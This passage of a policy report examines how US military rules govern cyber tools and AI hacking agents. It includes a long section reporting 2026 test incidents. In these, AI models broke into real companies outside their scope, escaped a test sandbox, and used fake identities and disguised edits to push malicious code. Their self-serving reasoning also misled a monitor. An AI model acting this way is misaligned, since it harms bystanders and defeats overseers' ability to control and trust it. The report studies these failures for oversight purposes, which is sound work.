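The exclusion most likely survived the 2023 revision through inertia. The department was still trying to make the review process work for ordinary weapons. A spokesperson told Breaking Defense in 2019 that no weapon had yet been required to go through senior review, and Scharre told the same outlet that the old directive had not made clear how to start one. Much of the new material, including the flowchart and the working group, was meant to fix this. Extending the directive to cyber tools would have been a major change, and officials wanted to keep the revision small. This explanation too is an inference. Someone may have proposed covering cyber tools in 2022 and lost the argument, but no public account of that has appeared.

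## What approvals do military cyber capabilities need instead?

The US military controls a new cyber tool at two main points. Before a service acquires the tool, a lawyer may have to check that it can be used lawfully. Before anyone uses it on a foreign network, a commander, the Secretary of Defense or the president approves the operation. Congress usually finds out afterwards. If the tool contains AI, the Pentagon's general AI rules also apply. No public rule requires senior officials to judge whether a cyber tool can safely choose its own targets, but several of the most important rules are secret, so there may be other controls.

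### The weapons legal review

DoD Directive 5000.01, on acquisition, requires the weapons legal review, and Directive 2311.01 makes it part of the department's program for complying with the law of war. Both were still on the Department of War's official list of directives, *DoW Issuances*, in August 2026. The current edition of 2311.01 dates from July 2020. The current edition of 5000.01 dates from September 2020 and was amended in July 2022. The requirement predates these editions. In a reply to the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, the Department of Defense quoted a 2007 edition of 5000.01 that required any weapon the department buys to be consistent with domestic law, treaties, customary international law and the law of armed conflict.

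Under the Pentagon's Law of War Manual, the reviewing lawyer checks whether the law already prohibits that type of weapon, whether its intended use is calculated to cause superfluous injury, and whether it is inherently indiscriminate, meaning that nobody can aim it at a military target. No treaty bans a class of cyber weapons, and code seldom injures anyone directly, so the review of a cyber tool usually depends on whether it is indiscriminate. The manual's example of a tool that would fail is a destructive virus programmed to spread uncontrollably through civilian internet systems.

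Legal review is meant to catch weapons that nobody can aim, so it can approve one that is merely unreliable. Suppose a military service wants to use an AI hacking agent against the radar server in an enemy air defense headquarters. A lawyer will probably approve the agent if operators can give it a target and it usually stays on the networks that lead there. Breaking into an outside contractor's machine in one test run would not by itself make the agent indiscriminate, just as occasional misses don't make a missile indiscriminate. For a missile, Directive 3000.09 addresses unreliability through testing and design requirements, but the exclusion removes those requirements for the agent.

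The manual does not treat a weapon as unlawful just because it is autonomous. It interprets the law of war as placing duties on the people who use a weapon rather than on the weapon. The lawyer therefore has no separate duty to find out how many steps an agent takes between human decisions, whether its operators understand it, or whether they can stop it. A careful lawyer could still refuse to sign without test results, which would help show whether anyone can aim the agent, but no public rule sets a minimum amount of evidence.

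Guidance for these lawyers was written for older tools. *Air Force Cyber Law Primer* (Davis and Biller, 2022) told Air Force lawyers that AI development was "in the early stages" and that a few central offices would probably keep managing its contracts.

Under the manual, some cyber capabilities are not weapons, and each service decides which capabilities its lawyers must review. The Air Force has taken the broadest approach. A 2011 instruction, which it merged into its general law of war instruction in 2018, required reviews of cyber capabilities as well as weapons. It defined a cyber capability as a device or software payload intended to disrupt, deny, degrade, negate, impair or destroy an adversary's computer systems, data or activities. Software that only provided access for copying data did not count. The Navy's definition of a weapon depends on whether a device is intended to injure,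 damage, destroy or disable people or property. A tool that freezes a server for an hour arguably disables property, but a Navy lawyer could reasonably disagree.

These definitions work best for a tool with one purpose. An AI hacking agent that copies files can also erase them if someone changes its instructions. If a service acquires the agent for espionage, its lawyers might conclude that the agent needs no review, even though it is fully capable of an attack. The lawyers would then have to notice when a unit starts using it for another purpose.

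An agent can also write new software in the middle of an operation. If it finds an unknown flaw in the radar server and writes a program to exploit it, that program arguably fits the Air Force's definition of a cyber capability, yet no lawyer has reviewed it. It is probably most practical to treat the agent as the weapon and its programs as part of how the weapon works, but no public rule settles this. The Air Force's instruction extended reviews to weapons that the service modifies, but there is no public guidance on whether replacing the language model inside an agent counts as a modification.

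### From presidential approval to delegation

Even after a tool passes a legal review, the Pentagon needs authority for the operation before using the tool. Presidents have set special rules for cyber operations.

Obama's secret order of October 2012 was Presidential Policy Directive 20, which the *Guardian* published in June 2013 after Edward Snowden leaked it. The order required the president's approval for operations with "significant consequences", which included loss of life, significant damage to property, serious retaliation against the United States, and serious harm to foreign policy or the economy. This requirement also covered espionage. Officials who proposed an operation had to weigh the risk of retaliation, the possible loss of intelligence and the effect on the stability of the internet. The order also said that cyber operations can affect places other than the intended target.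 In an emergency, the Secretary of Defense could act against an imminent threat without waiting for the president.

Former officials have said that significant operations also needed approval from several agencies, according to the Congressional Research Service. Supporters of a more active Cyber Command found this far too slow. John Bolton, Trump's national security adviser in 2018, wrote in his memoir that cyber operations were "frozen solid" when he arrived. CyberScoop's *Biden set to approve expansive authorities for Pentagon to carry out cyber* reported in November 2022 that James Lewis of the Center for Strategic and International Studies blamed the State Department for taking a long time to agree to operations.

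Trump replaced Obama's order in August 2018 with National Security Presidential Memorandum 13 (NSPM-13). The White House acknowledged the change the next month but has never published the text. Paul Ney, then the Pentagon's top lawyer, said in 2020 that it allowed the president to delegate "well-defined authorities" to the Secretary of Defense for "time-sensitive military operations in cyberspace." In practice, this let the Pentagon and Cyber Command authorize operations without White House approval, according to CyberScoop's *Biden administration is studying whether to scale back Trump-era cyber authorities*. An early, well-known use was the 2018 operation that cut off internet access at a Russian troll farm that had spread disinformation around the 2016 election.

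It is hard to tell how far down the delegation goes. The Congressional Research Service says NSPM-13 "reportedly" gives more authority to the commander of Cyber Command, a four-star general, who may be able to pass some of it to subordinates. Ney's phrase "well-defined" suggests that each delegation has limits, perhaps on the adversary, the kind of effect or the length of the campaign, but the limits are not public.

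Congress has also made it easier to delegate approval. The defense authorization act for fiscal year 2019 lets the president and the Secretary authorize Cyber Command to respond to an "active, systematic, and ongoing campaign" of attacks in cyberspace by Russia, China, North Korea or Iran. The 2023 act added similar authority to respond to attacks by any foreign power on the government or critical infrastructure. One authorization under these laws could cover many operations.

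The Biden administration considered taking some of this authority back. Michael Daniel, who had coordinated cybersecurity policy in the Obama White House, argued that the Pentagon emphasized speed and agility and gave too little weight to other concerns, such as the risk that a country would see an operation on its territory as violating its sovereignty (CyberScoop's *State to gain authorities to monitor DOD cyber ops*). Cyber operations often run through privately owned computers in third countries, and the State Department complained that the original NSPM-13 largely kept it from telling those countries.

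The Pentagon mostly won. CyberScoop reported in November 2022 that the Pentagon had kept key parts of its 2018 authority and that, in return, the White House would receive details of planned operations well in advance. Other agencies could raise concerns about operations through a "documented dispute resolution process." The revised memorandum was still awaiting Biden's review at the time, and its text is also secret.

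NSPM-13's approval process, perhaps in revised form, probably still governs the Pentagon's cyber operations. *Navigating the New Presidential Memorandum on Transnational Cyber Enabled Crime*, published by the law firm Wiley in August 2026, compares the new memorandum with NSPM-13 and describes NSPM-13 as the source of the review process for the department's offensive operations. The new memorandum covers private companies' operations against cybercriminals, which require the government's express written approval. It does not change the rules for military tools.

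All of these procedures work only if planners can describe an operation before it starts. With an AI hacking agent, planners may not know which country the contractor's backup machine is in until the agent is inside the machine. An official could deal with this by approving the agent for a list of networks and requiring it to stay within them. Without the text of NSPM-13, nobody outside the government can say whether approvals work this way or mention AI at all.

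### Rules of engagement

Once an operation is approved, the unit carries it out under rules of engagement, which are orders about when and how military units may use force. For a cyber unit, these might put certain networks off limits or require the unit to call a higher headquarters before deleting data. They are the most natural place for a rule that a person must approve particular steps of an AI hacking agent's work. The rules for cyber units are secret, so the public does not know whether any such rule exists.

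According to the Congressional Research Service, DoD policy is that the fundamental principles of the law of war also apply to cyberspace operations. In an attack, a commander must distinguish military targets from civilian ones, avoid excessive harm to civilians and take feasible precautions. But the Law of War Manual does not count every cyber operation as an attack. It excludes defacing a government website, for example, or briefly disrupting internet service. An agent could therefore pass through dozens of civilian computers on its way to a radar server without triggering the stricter rules for attacks, though it might still alarm the computers' owners or their government.

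### What Congress is told

Three sections of Title 10 of the U.S. Code, the part on the armed forces, cover military cyber operations. They mainly require the Secretary to inform Congress, and none lets Congress block an operation.

The U.S. Code's *Authorities concerning military cyber operations* (Section 394) directs the Secretary to prepare for cyber operations and to conduct them "when appropriately authorized." Congress expanded it in 2018 to confirm that the military may operate in cyberspace outside hostilities, and to classify secret military cyber operations as "traditional military activity." That classification exempts them from the written presidential finding and notice to the intelligence committees required for a covert action, such as a CIA operation.

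For a secret operation to qualify under the section, the president or the Secretary must authorize it. The Secretary need not read every proposal, since a commander can presumably act under a plan that the Secretary has already approved. The Secretary must also brief the defense committees every quarter on the cyber operations of the previous three months.

Section 395 of Title 10 of the U.S. Code requires faster notice of sensitive operations. The Secretary must inform the defense committees in writing within 48 hours after one takes place. An operation is sensitive if the armed forces intend it to have a cyber effect on a foreign country or foreign terrorist organization with which the United States is not openly engaged in hostilities. It must also carry at least a medium estimated risk of collateral effects, political retaliation, unwanted detection, or an intelligence gain or loss. The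 Secretary can treat other operations as sensitive too.

This list gives a rare public view of how the military plans cyber operations. It implies that planners estimate collateral effects and the chance of detection, and that they write a political-military assessment as part of a "concept of operations." Those estimates are only as good as the planners' predictions of what the tool will do. Planners can count the machines vulnerable to a worm that exploits one known flaw, but for an AI hacking agent they would need results from many test runs, which the section does not require.

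An operation also qualifies if it results in medium or high collateral effects. For example, the agent might shut down a hospital's server on its way to the radar network, even though the planners expected almost no collateral effects. The Secretary would have to report that operation if someone noticed the damage and rated it at least medium. A detour through the contractor's machine that caused no damage would not by itself trigger a report.

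The section also doesn't require 48-hour notice of cyber operations against a country once the United States is openly fighting it, though the quarterly briefings still cover those operations. Operations against an ordinary criminal gang seem to fall outside the section too, because its definition names only countries, their armed and proxy forces, and terrorist organizations.

Section 396 requires the Secretary to send the committees the "aggregated results" of legal reviews of cyber capabilities intended for use as weapons every quarter, and to notify them within 48 hours after the military uses one as a weapon. These reports are the closest thing in public law to a register of American cyber weapons, but a committee could receive a summary of twenty tools without learning that one of them is an AI hacking agent.

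The wording of the U.S. Code is also narrow because it refers to reviews by a "military department" and to the use of capabilities that a military department has approved. These are the Departments of the Army, Navy and Air Force. Cyber Command is a combatant command, so a review by its own lawyers would arguably not count. The section relies on Directive 5000.01 for the legal review, and it requires the Secretary to report the results of reviews but not to conduct them.

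Sections 395 and 396 both exempt covert action and training exercises to which every affected country has consented. The official print of all three sections dates from August 2025, before the 2026 defense authorization act. The U.S. Code's *Notification requirements for sensitive military cyber operations*, as checked in January 2026, and its *Notification requirements for cyber weapons*, from an April 2026 release, still contain the same main duties.

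### The AI Ethical Principles

The department adopted its five AI Ethical Principles in February 2020, as the Associated Press' *Pentagon adopts new ethical principles for using AI in war* (2020) reported. They are:

- responsible: people exercise appropriate judgment and care, and remain responsible for what AI does
- equitable: the department takes steps to minimize unintended bias
- traceable: staff understand the technology and can audit its methods and data
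- reliable: AI has well-defined uses, and the department tests it for those uses throughout its life
- governable: people can disengage or deactivate a system that behaves in unintended ways

The principles apply to AI in combat and outside it, with no exception for cyber tools. An AI hacking agent should therefore have well-defined uses, test results and a way to shut it down. But the principles are short and general. Directive 3000.09 requires three officials to consider them before signing off on an autonomous missile, while no public rule requires the same for a cyber tool.

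It is less clear how much weight the principles carry in 2026. No public order cancels them. The official notice, *DOD Adopts 5 Principles of Artificial Intelligence Ethics* (Lopez, 2020), was still on the website of the Pentagon's chief information officer in June 2026, and the Department of the Air Force still listed the principles on its site in March. These pages are weak evidence that the principles still apply, though, because offices often forget to take old pages down. Some senators also seem to have had doubts. S. 4697, a 2026 Senate bill, defines the principles "as in effect on January 1, 2025," which preserves the bill's meaning if the department has changed or dropped them since.

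### The January 2026 memoranda

The doubts come largely from Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth's changes. On January 9, 2026, the department issued three memoranda on AI, data and innovation, which Holland & Knight's *Department of War's Artificial Intelligence-First Agenda* (2026) summarizes as an agenda for working at "wartime speed". The main one, the AI strategy (Department of War, 2026), is addressed to the combatant commanders and the directors of the defense agencies, among others, so it reaches both Cyber Command and the National Security Agency.

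The strategy's section on "Responsible AI" is subtitled "Out with Utopian Idealism, In with Hard-Nosed Realism." According to Defense One (2026), responsible AI and ethical considerations are among the "blockers" the department now wants to remove. The section itself criticizes diversity programs and "social ideology" more than testing or human control. One could conclude that it leaves the principles on reliability and governability in place, but an official who wants to field an AI tool quickly could read it as permission to ignore them.

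Hegseth also created a Barrier Removal Board, which meets monthly and can waive any non-statutory requirement that slows the delivery of AI, according to GovCIO's *Hegseth Unveils ‘Wartime Footing’ for Military AI in Strategy Document*. The board therefore cannot waive notice to Congress under sections 394 to 396. As written, its power covers the ethical principles and the department's internal testing rules. It might also cover the review procedure in Directive 5000.01, which is an internal order too, although the United States would still have to follow the law of war. There is no public sign that the board has waived a weapons legal review.

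The Arms Control Association adds that a January 9 order requires AI vendors to accept "any lawful use" of their models. Under the order, a company that sells the Pentagon a language model could no longer contractually forbid its use in cyberattacks. Some vendors' usage policies had been an extra, unofficial control on such use.

### NSPM-11 and the rules it replaced

NSPM-11, Trump's June 2026 memorandum on AI, is in force and applies to cyber tools. It requires all AI that the national security agencies adopt to be "reliable, robust, steerable, and controllable," and calls for "testing, evaluation, validation, and verification." The White House defines controllability as the ability to monitor a system's operation and outcomes and "take corrective action as needed." This is the most direct public requirement that operators be able to monitor and correct a military AI hacking agent.

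The demand is still broad. Operators could arguably meet it by reading the agent's logs each morning, or by watching each command, ready to shut the agent off. These are very different levels of control for an agent that can cross a network in minutes. The memorandum leaves such details to later documents. One is a policy on AI in national security systems, due by September 3. Another is a set of standard testing methods. The Secretary (acting through the director of the National Security Agency) and the Director of National Intelligence had to submit these methods for White House review by October 3. The memorandum does not guarantee that all of them will be made public.

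NSPM-11 also makes commanders "responsible and accountable," but the obligations in that passage are limited to free speech, ideological bias, unlawful surveillance and the privacy of Americans. A commander whose agent wrecks a foreign hospital's network would answer for it under the law of war and ordinary military discipline, not under this passage.

The memorandum gives the government sole control over stopping its AI. No company may have the ability to disable or degrade a system that the military depends on, and Crowell's *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI and Streamline Procurement* notes that agencies must use contract clauses to ensure this. The rule makes military sense because a vendor should not be able to switch off a tool during a war. But it also means that if operators lose control of an agent built on a commercial model, the developer cannot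 step in to stop it.

NSPM-11 rescinded National Security Memorandum 25 and its "associated guidance." That guidance presumably includes a framework that the Biden White House published in October 2024, which had a rule close to a review of AI hacking agents. The framework's list of "high-impact" AI uses included deploying malicious software that lets AI write or rewrite code without human oversight, if this risked unintended behavior, autonomous spread, or physical damage to critical infrastructure.

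Agencies had to assess the risks of a high-impact use, test the AI in realistic conditions, train its operators, keep it under human oversight and monitor it after deployment. An agency's chief AI officer could waive these steps, and no panel of senior officials had to approve the software. But the framework explicitly covered AI in cyber tools, and no public replacement for that item has appeared.

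The Pentagon has also published newer guidance on using AI to help develop software. *Pentagon sets procedures for AI-assisted software development* (Harper, 2026) reports on rules for "Accelerated Mission Software" that took effect on September 8. These rules may affect how a contractor writes a hacking tool, but they would not settle how much freedom an AI hacking agent should have once it is running.

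### How the cyber rules compare with senior review

The public cyber rules have at best a partial equivalent for each of the main tests in senior review. If the military uses the same agent in fifty operations, someone must authorize each operation, but only one lawyer may have examined the agent.

The cyber rules come closest to the directive on civilian approval. The president or the Secretary must authorize a secret military operation for it to count as a traditional military activity, and both outrank the officials who carry out senior review. The department also has a civilian head of cyber policy, a post Katherine Sutton held when she discussed the department's cyber posture with Congress in April (Sutton (2026), in *Testimony Before the House Armed Services Committee*). The Congressional Research Service describes the job as overseeing cyber policy and supervising the review of cyber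 budgets. No public rule requires her, or any other senior civilian, to approve a tool before a unit uses it.

| Test in senior review | Public equivalent for cyber tools | What the public rules contain | What secrecy hides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Design for human judgment | Partial | The AI Ethical Principles call for appropriate judgment and care, but nobody has to show that a tool's design allows it | Whether rules of engagement require a person to approve particular steps |
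| Limits on time and area | None | The legal review covers only whether operators can aim the tool | Whether approvals under NSPM-13 limit an operation's networks, countries or duration |
| Ability to stop | Partial | The "governable" principle and NSPM-11's demand for controllability, with no public test of either for cyber tools | Whether operators must prove that they can stop an agent inside a foreign network |
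| Realistic testing | Partial | NSPM-11 and the "reliable" principle require testing, but not specifically against an adaptive opponent | What happens on the department's cyber test ranges, whose governing directive is restricted |
| New review after changes | Partial | The Air Force has required legal reviews of modified weapons, with no public rule on new AI models or code that an agent writes | Whether Cyber Command retests an agent after an update |
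| Monitoring | Partial | NSPM-11 requires the ability to monitor AI, and Congress receives reports on operations | Whether anyone tracks changes in an agent's behavior between operations |
| Senior civilian sign-off | Partial | The president or the Secretary authorizes secret operations, directly or through an approved plan, but need not approve the tool | Which operations a commander may approve alone |

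## What is known about how AI hacking agents behave?

Officials wrote the design and testing rules in Directive 3000.09 mainly to prevent unintended engagements, such as attacks on the wrong target, and to make weapons stop attacking when they should. No public data show how well a military AI hacking agent avoids unintended engagements or stops when it should. The nearest evidence comes from 2026, when commercial AI models broke into real organizations' systems during hacking tests. Several attacked the wrong target, and some continued after recognizing that the target was real.

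### How the tests went wrong

AI developers often measure hacking ability with "capture the flag" exercises. The tester builds a small network for a fictional company, hides secret information (the flag) on one of its machines, and leaves the model to break in and retrieve it. For these tests, developers usually switch off the filters that block hacking in their public products, to see what the model can do without them.

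Irregular, a security company in San Francisco, ran exercises of this kind for Anthropic, Meta and Google. The exercise networks should have had no internet access, but a configuration error left a connection open. Sabin (2026), in *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap*, cites a person familiar with the matter who said that Irregular and the developers had not fully agreed on procedures and safeguards. Anthropic's prompts stated that its models were in a simulation without internet access, but did not list the systems in scope or limit where a model could look for the flag.

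Anthropic found its cases only when it searched about 141,000 of its own past test runs, after OpenAI disclosed a separate breach on July 21, 2026. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published on July 30, describes three incidents. The two victims the company had reached by then had not noticed the intrusions. In August, Anthropic found a fourth incident that its first search had missed. It then widened the search to about 481 million test and training transcripts, using software to review them, and found nothing else as serious.

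The four incidents involved seven runs in all. It is hard to calculate a failure rate from that number because many of the other models may never have found a way to get online.

In September Anthropic published *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, a much longer study of the four cases. Anthropic's researchers read the reasoning the models wrote between actions, questioned the models about it, and replayed parts of the sessions with altered evidence. Most of the detailed evidence about wrong targets and stopping comes from this study. Anthropic has also agreed to give METR, an independent evaluation organization, access to the transcripts and to staff so that it can investigate the incidents.

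### Attacks on the wrong target

Claude Opus 4.7, one of the four Anthropic models involved, spent most of its session attacking the right machine without success. It then searched more widely and found a real company with nearly the same name as the fictional company in the exercise. In its written reasoning, it described the site as real and its users as real people. But it took the similar name and the open connection as signs that the site was part of the exercise, so it downloaded user records and deleted an account. The same mistake about the same company occurred in four separate runs.

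Google's Gemini made a similar mistake in May 2026, again in an exercise where the fictional company shared its name with a real one. According to Sabin, the model got into three companies' systems, once by guessing passwords and twice by using publicly available login details. It reportedly took no information (Kerns (2026), in *Gemini hacked multiple companies in cybersecurity test gone awry*). Irregular said it had notified the affected developers in late July. Google confirmed the incidents in September, after the *Wall Street Journal* reported them, and said it had contacted the companies and worked with Irregular on changes to the tests.

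Two other Claude models attacked outsiders after losing their assigned targets. In one exercise, the target machine shut down automatically after 24 hours. The model, an unreleased one that Anthropic uses for research, scanned roughly 9,000 possible targets looking for it. It mistook some unrelated organizations' neighboring machines for those of other contestants and broke into one. In the other exercise, in January 2026, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 accidentally made its target unreachable. It later gained control of a stranger's machine and read one person's private information.

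Claude Mythos 5 did damage without choosing its first victims. It published a malicious software package in a public registry because it expected the fictional company's systems to install it. The registry removed the package within an hour, but 15 outside systems had already run it. Anthropic believes that all 15 belonged to security companies that check new packages for malware. One of these companies leaked its login details, and the model chose to use them to enter the company's live database, though it had not aimed the package at that company.

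In three of the four Anthropic cases, the model turned to outside targets after its assigned target had resisted it or gone offline. Testers who set only solvable tasks could easily miss this behavior. Anthropic admitted it had never run an exercise that had no solution within its scope and contained signs of both simulation and reality.

Much less is known about Meta's case. The company disclosed on August 5 that one of its models had hacked another company during testing, according to Reuters' *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (2026). Meta blamed a misconfiguration by Irregular and said the model had exploited a flaw in a third party's service. It promised a report after its investigation. ABC News' *Meta says its AI model hacked another company* (2026) does not quote Meta on what instructions the model had or what ended the intrusion.

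Anthropic's, Google's and Meta's cases all involved the same testing company and, according to Irregular, the same underlying problem, so they are poor evidence of how often such failures happen. They show that models from three developers attacked organizations outside the exercise after being accidentally connected to the internet.

### Cases without a false promise of isolation

One could blame the testers for most of this, because they told the Claude models that nothing they could reach was real. A person given the same false briefing might also have attacked the wrong company. This defense is weaker for an incident at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), the British government body that tests advanced AI models.

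AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) covers 122 runs of a hacking challenge with seven models. AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access so that they could download tools. In 10 of the runs, agents took a total of 19 actions against real people or organizations outside the scope of the test. Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in one of its 35 runs. These figures imply that Mythos 5 left the scope in nine of its 43 runs and that the other five models always stayed within it.

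In the most serious sequence, a Mythos 5 agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project. It invented several identities and used them to press the project's human maintainer to approve the code. When somebody challenged the code in public, the agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless. The maintainer refused to approve the code. Another agent left public messages offering to work with other agents on the challenge, and later agents found and reused accounts it had left behind.

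AISI's security staff noticed unusual data leaving a test system on July 28, three days after the behavior began, and stopped every run within an hour of the alert. AISI found no evidence of real harm. The agents never tried to break out of the isolated machines they ran on, but AISI had not limited whom they could act against, either in their instructions or through network controls.

In some runs, a faulty prompt from the testers led the agent to conclude that it could not solve the challenge without leaving the intended scope. AISI says this does not fully explain the behavior, because agents also left the scope in some runs where they had what they needed to solve the task properly. AISI could not say how far the agents understood that they were dealing with real people.

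OpenAI's breach is different again, because its models escaped the isolated test environment that was supposed to contain them. They got out through a previously unknown software flaw and then broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. According to ABC News, they apparently chose the company because it held information they needed for their task, so this was probably not a case of mistaken identity. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), citing OpenAI's technical account, reports that the agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and downloaded four private code repositories. They also got into OpenAI's internal systems, where they could read 956 stored secrets, including some for its security monitoring tool.

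### What makes an agent stop

The 2026 models have a mixed record on stopping. Gemini stopped as soon as it recognized that it had reached real companies, according to Sabin. Opus 4.7 kept going until the victim's system stopped responding, and Mythos 5 was preparing another malicious package when its session ran out of time.

After losing its target, the early version of Opus 4.6 tried to give up by using a command that should have ended the exercise, but an error in Anthropic's test software kept the command from working. It tried seven more times during the session and continued the task between attempts. It stopped only when it had used up its computing allowance.

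Anthropic also tested what would have changed the models' behavior. Researchers restarted each model from a point in its original session, changed its input, and counted how often it continued.

| Model | What researchers added or changed | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | No reminder of scope | Never stopped |
| Mythos 5 | A reminder to touch only the systems named in the task, just before the next action | Stopped in 90% of replays |
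| Mythos 5 | The same reminder three turns earlier | Stopped in 40% |
| Mythos 5 | A flat statement that the machine was live on the public internet | Never uploaded the package by the original route, but looked for a simulated one in 22% |
| Opus 4.7 | Nothing | Engaged the real site in about 69% |
| Opus 4.7 | A record showing that the company was years old | Engaged it in about 67% |
| Opus 4.7 | A notice on the site forbidding access | Engaged it in about 23%, almost always only reading |
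| Opus 4.7 | A note from the operator forbidding access | Never engaged it |
| Research model | Permission to quit without penalty if the environment failed | Quit within four turns of finding its target gone, every time |

Clear orders about scope worked far better than evidence the models had to interpret, but their effect faded quickly. With Mythos 5, one intervening turn cut the effect of the reminder from 90% to 55%. Anthropic suspects that a model's recent actions outweigh an earlier instruction. The sessions lasted between 10 and 34 hours and some contained around 2,000 actions, so an instruction given only at the start would soon have been many actions old.

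In one case, the research model stopped by itself when it came across a real company's name, and in July Anthropic took this as a reason for cautious optimism about newer models. But when researchers replayed that moment, the model stopped within ten actions only 5.5% of the time. They could not tell whether it would have stopped later in the other replays.

Replays are imperfect because another model generates the outside systems' responses, and because the replayed model starts with a history of harmful actions, which may encourage more. Comparisons between conditions are therefore more reliable than the individual percentages.

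### Reasoning that misleads the model and its supervisors

In July Anthropic considered its incidents closer to an operational failure than to a fault in the models. By September it had concluded that the models were at fault too. The problems it identified were reckless pursuit of the task and biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence in whatever way lets it continue.

The best evidence of bias comes from showing fresh copies of Mythos 5 each piece of output the model had received during its session, without the surrounding history. The copies classified 79% of the pieces as signs of a real system, whereas the model's reasoning during the session had clearly identified such signs about 1% of the time. At one point the model wrote that publishing the package on the real internet would be a real attack and not acceptable, but its reasoning then returned to the conclusion that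 everything was simulated.

Asking an agent what it is doing is an unreliable check. Researchers paused the Mythos 5 session at many points and asked the agent whether its actions might affect real systems. Up to 88% of its answers acknowledged that they might shortly after it settled on its plan, but almost none did by the time it published the package. It also admitted possible harm more often when the question came as a private note that its operators would not read, in 27% of answers rather than 13%.

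Biased reasoning can also mislead software that supervises an agent. Anthropic ran the old transcripts through one of its monitors that reviews sessions after they end. The monitor flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions, because it relied on the model's explanation that nothing was real. When researchers removed the explanations, leaving only the actions and results, it flagged about half. Newer monitors that block actions as they happen caught the behavior reliably. A human supervisor who reads an agent's running commentary could presumably make the same mistake as the older monitor, though Anthropic did not test this.

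Anthropic found no sign that its models had goals beyond the exercise, worked together or hid what they had done. The AISI incident is more troubling in these respects because agents there used false identities, disguised earlier actions and reused each other's accounts, but AISI also traced that behavior to the assigned task. The agents used deception to finish the challenge, though AISI staff had never told them to deceive anyone.

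### Differences between models

Newer models did better in several of Anthropic's tests, but progress was uneven. The company built simulated exercises that could be solved only by going outside the permitted scope, and counted the runs in which a model took at least one severely harmful action, such as planting malicious software or breaking into a third party's system.

| Model | Runs with a severely harmful action | Runs with an attempt to leave the test environment in ordinary technical work |
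|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | 21% | 56% |
| Opus 4.7 | 22% | 48% |
| Opus 4.8 | 39% | 35% |
| Mythos 5 | 82% | 59% |
| Sonnet 5 | 12% | 26% |
| Opus 5 | 31% | 15% |
| Mythos 5.1 | 33% | 0% |

An automated tester was trying to provoke bad behavior in these runs, so the rates are probably higher than they would be in a fixed environment. In every harmful run, the model had also correctly treated at least part of its surroundings as fake, which makes the results hard to apply to operations on real networks. The comparison between models is more useful, and shows that a later model from the same developer can behave much worse than an earlier one. Replacing Opus 4.7 with Mythos 5 in a hacking agent would have made the agent more capable but also far more likely to leave its scope.

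Anthropic could not find a single cause for Mythos 5's behavior, but it regrets leaving some tasks it had prepared during training out of the final version. These tasks were impossible to complete legitimately and rewarded the model for accepting failure. Anthropic left them out partly because it suspected that they made the model lazy. Later experiments suggested that this suspicion was probably wrong and that the tasks reduce biased reasoning.

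### Skill and independence

These errors matter more because, by May 2026, AI hacking agents could get far without help. AISI measures hacking ability on cyber ranges, simulated networks built to resemble real ones, where an agent has to work through many steps without assistance. *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* (Shah, 2026) quotes AISI's results for a newer version of Mythos Preview, an earlier Anthropic model. The newer version completed one range in 6 of 10 attempts and the other, which no model had solved before, in 3 of 10.

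A success rate of 3 in 10 is enough for an attacker who can keep trying, but it is much less useful to a commander who needs a radar server to fail at a particular hour. The ranges give an agent credit for reaching the end of the course, but they do not measure whether it would avoid harming a bystander's computer along the way. In the 2026 incidents, the models did not need advanced skill to do harm. The three Claude models that Anthropic described in July got into real companies with basic techniques, such as exploiting weak passwords.

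Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes an operation by a group that the company identified as Chinese and state-sponsored. The group used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, against about 30 organizations and succeeded in a handful of cases. Anthropic estimated that AI did 80 to 90% of the hands-on work. The operators got the model to take part by presenting the work as defensive testing for a security company.

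People still made the important choices in that campaign. They picked the targets and decided when to move from studying a network to attacking it, whether to use stolen passwords, and what data to take. They also had reason to check the agent's work, because Claude sometimes reported passwords that did not work or presented public information as a secret discovery. Anthropic did not release the technical traces that would let outside researchers examine the campaign, so its estimate of the AI's share of the work depends on its own view of the group's activity.

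The campaign provides little evidence about agents attacking the wrong targets, because Anthropic studied what the attackers achieved, not whether the agent obeyed them. It shows that an agent can carry out most of an intrusion while people keep control of a few decisions.

### What the Pentagon has said, and how far the evidence applies

The Pentagon's public statements describe plans and purchases more than results. Cyber Command's budget request for fiscal year 2026 included $5 million to start a project on AI for cyberspace operations. In November 2025, *Forbes* reported that the command had signed a contract worth up to $12.6 million with Twenty, an American startup developing AI tools for offensive hacking. The department's January 2026 AI strategy includes an "Agent Network" project to develop AI agents for battle management and for decisions from campaign planning to strikes. None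 of this shows whether an American unit has let an AI hacking agent operate inside a foreign network, or how much freedom the agent had.

There is no public record of a US military AI agent attacking the wrong system, but this is only mildly reassuring. Military cyber operations are secret, and even Anthropic, which had complete transcripts, did not notice its earliest known incident for about seven months.

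A fielded military tool would differ from the tested models in ways that could make it safer. Its operators would presumably tell it which networks it may enter, and the replays suggest that such orders help, especially when software repeats them just before each risky step. Operators could also block addresses outside the approved list, which could protect other networks if the agent disobeyed. They would have no reason to tell an agent on a real mission that its surroundings were simulated.

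Other differences point the opposite way. A military agent would need internet access or some other route into foreign networks, so its operators could not rely on the complete isolation that was supposed to protect outsiders in Anthropic's tests. They would also have to remove or loosen the anti-hacking filters that Anthropic says would have blocked its three main incidents. Enemy networks contain decoys, misleading names and machines that belong to someone else, and an agent may lose its target halfway through a mission. An agent trained mostly on simulated networks might also treat real ones as simulations, since Anthropic suspects that its own models learned such a bias from training.

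## If the exclusion were deleted, would an AI hacking agent need senior review?

If the Pentagon deleted the exclusion and changed nothing else, only some AI hacking agents would need senior review. Directive 3000.09 would probably not cover an agent that only copies files, because it is not a weapon. An agent that attacks one server its operator has named would be exempt as a semi-autonomous weapon. An agent that decides for itself what to attack would probably need review, although officials could avoid it by interpreting an exemption for non-lethal weapons broadly.

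The directive's flow chart takes staff through four questions about a proposed weapon system:

1. Does an earlier senior review already cover the weapon, or is it only for semi-autonomous use?
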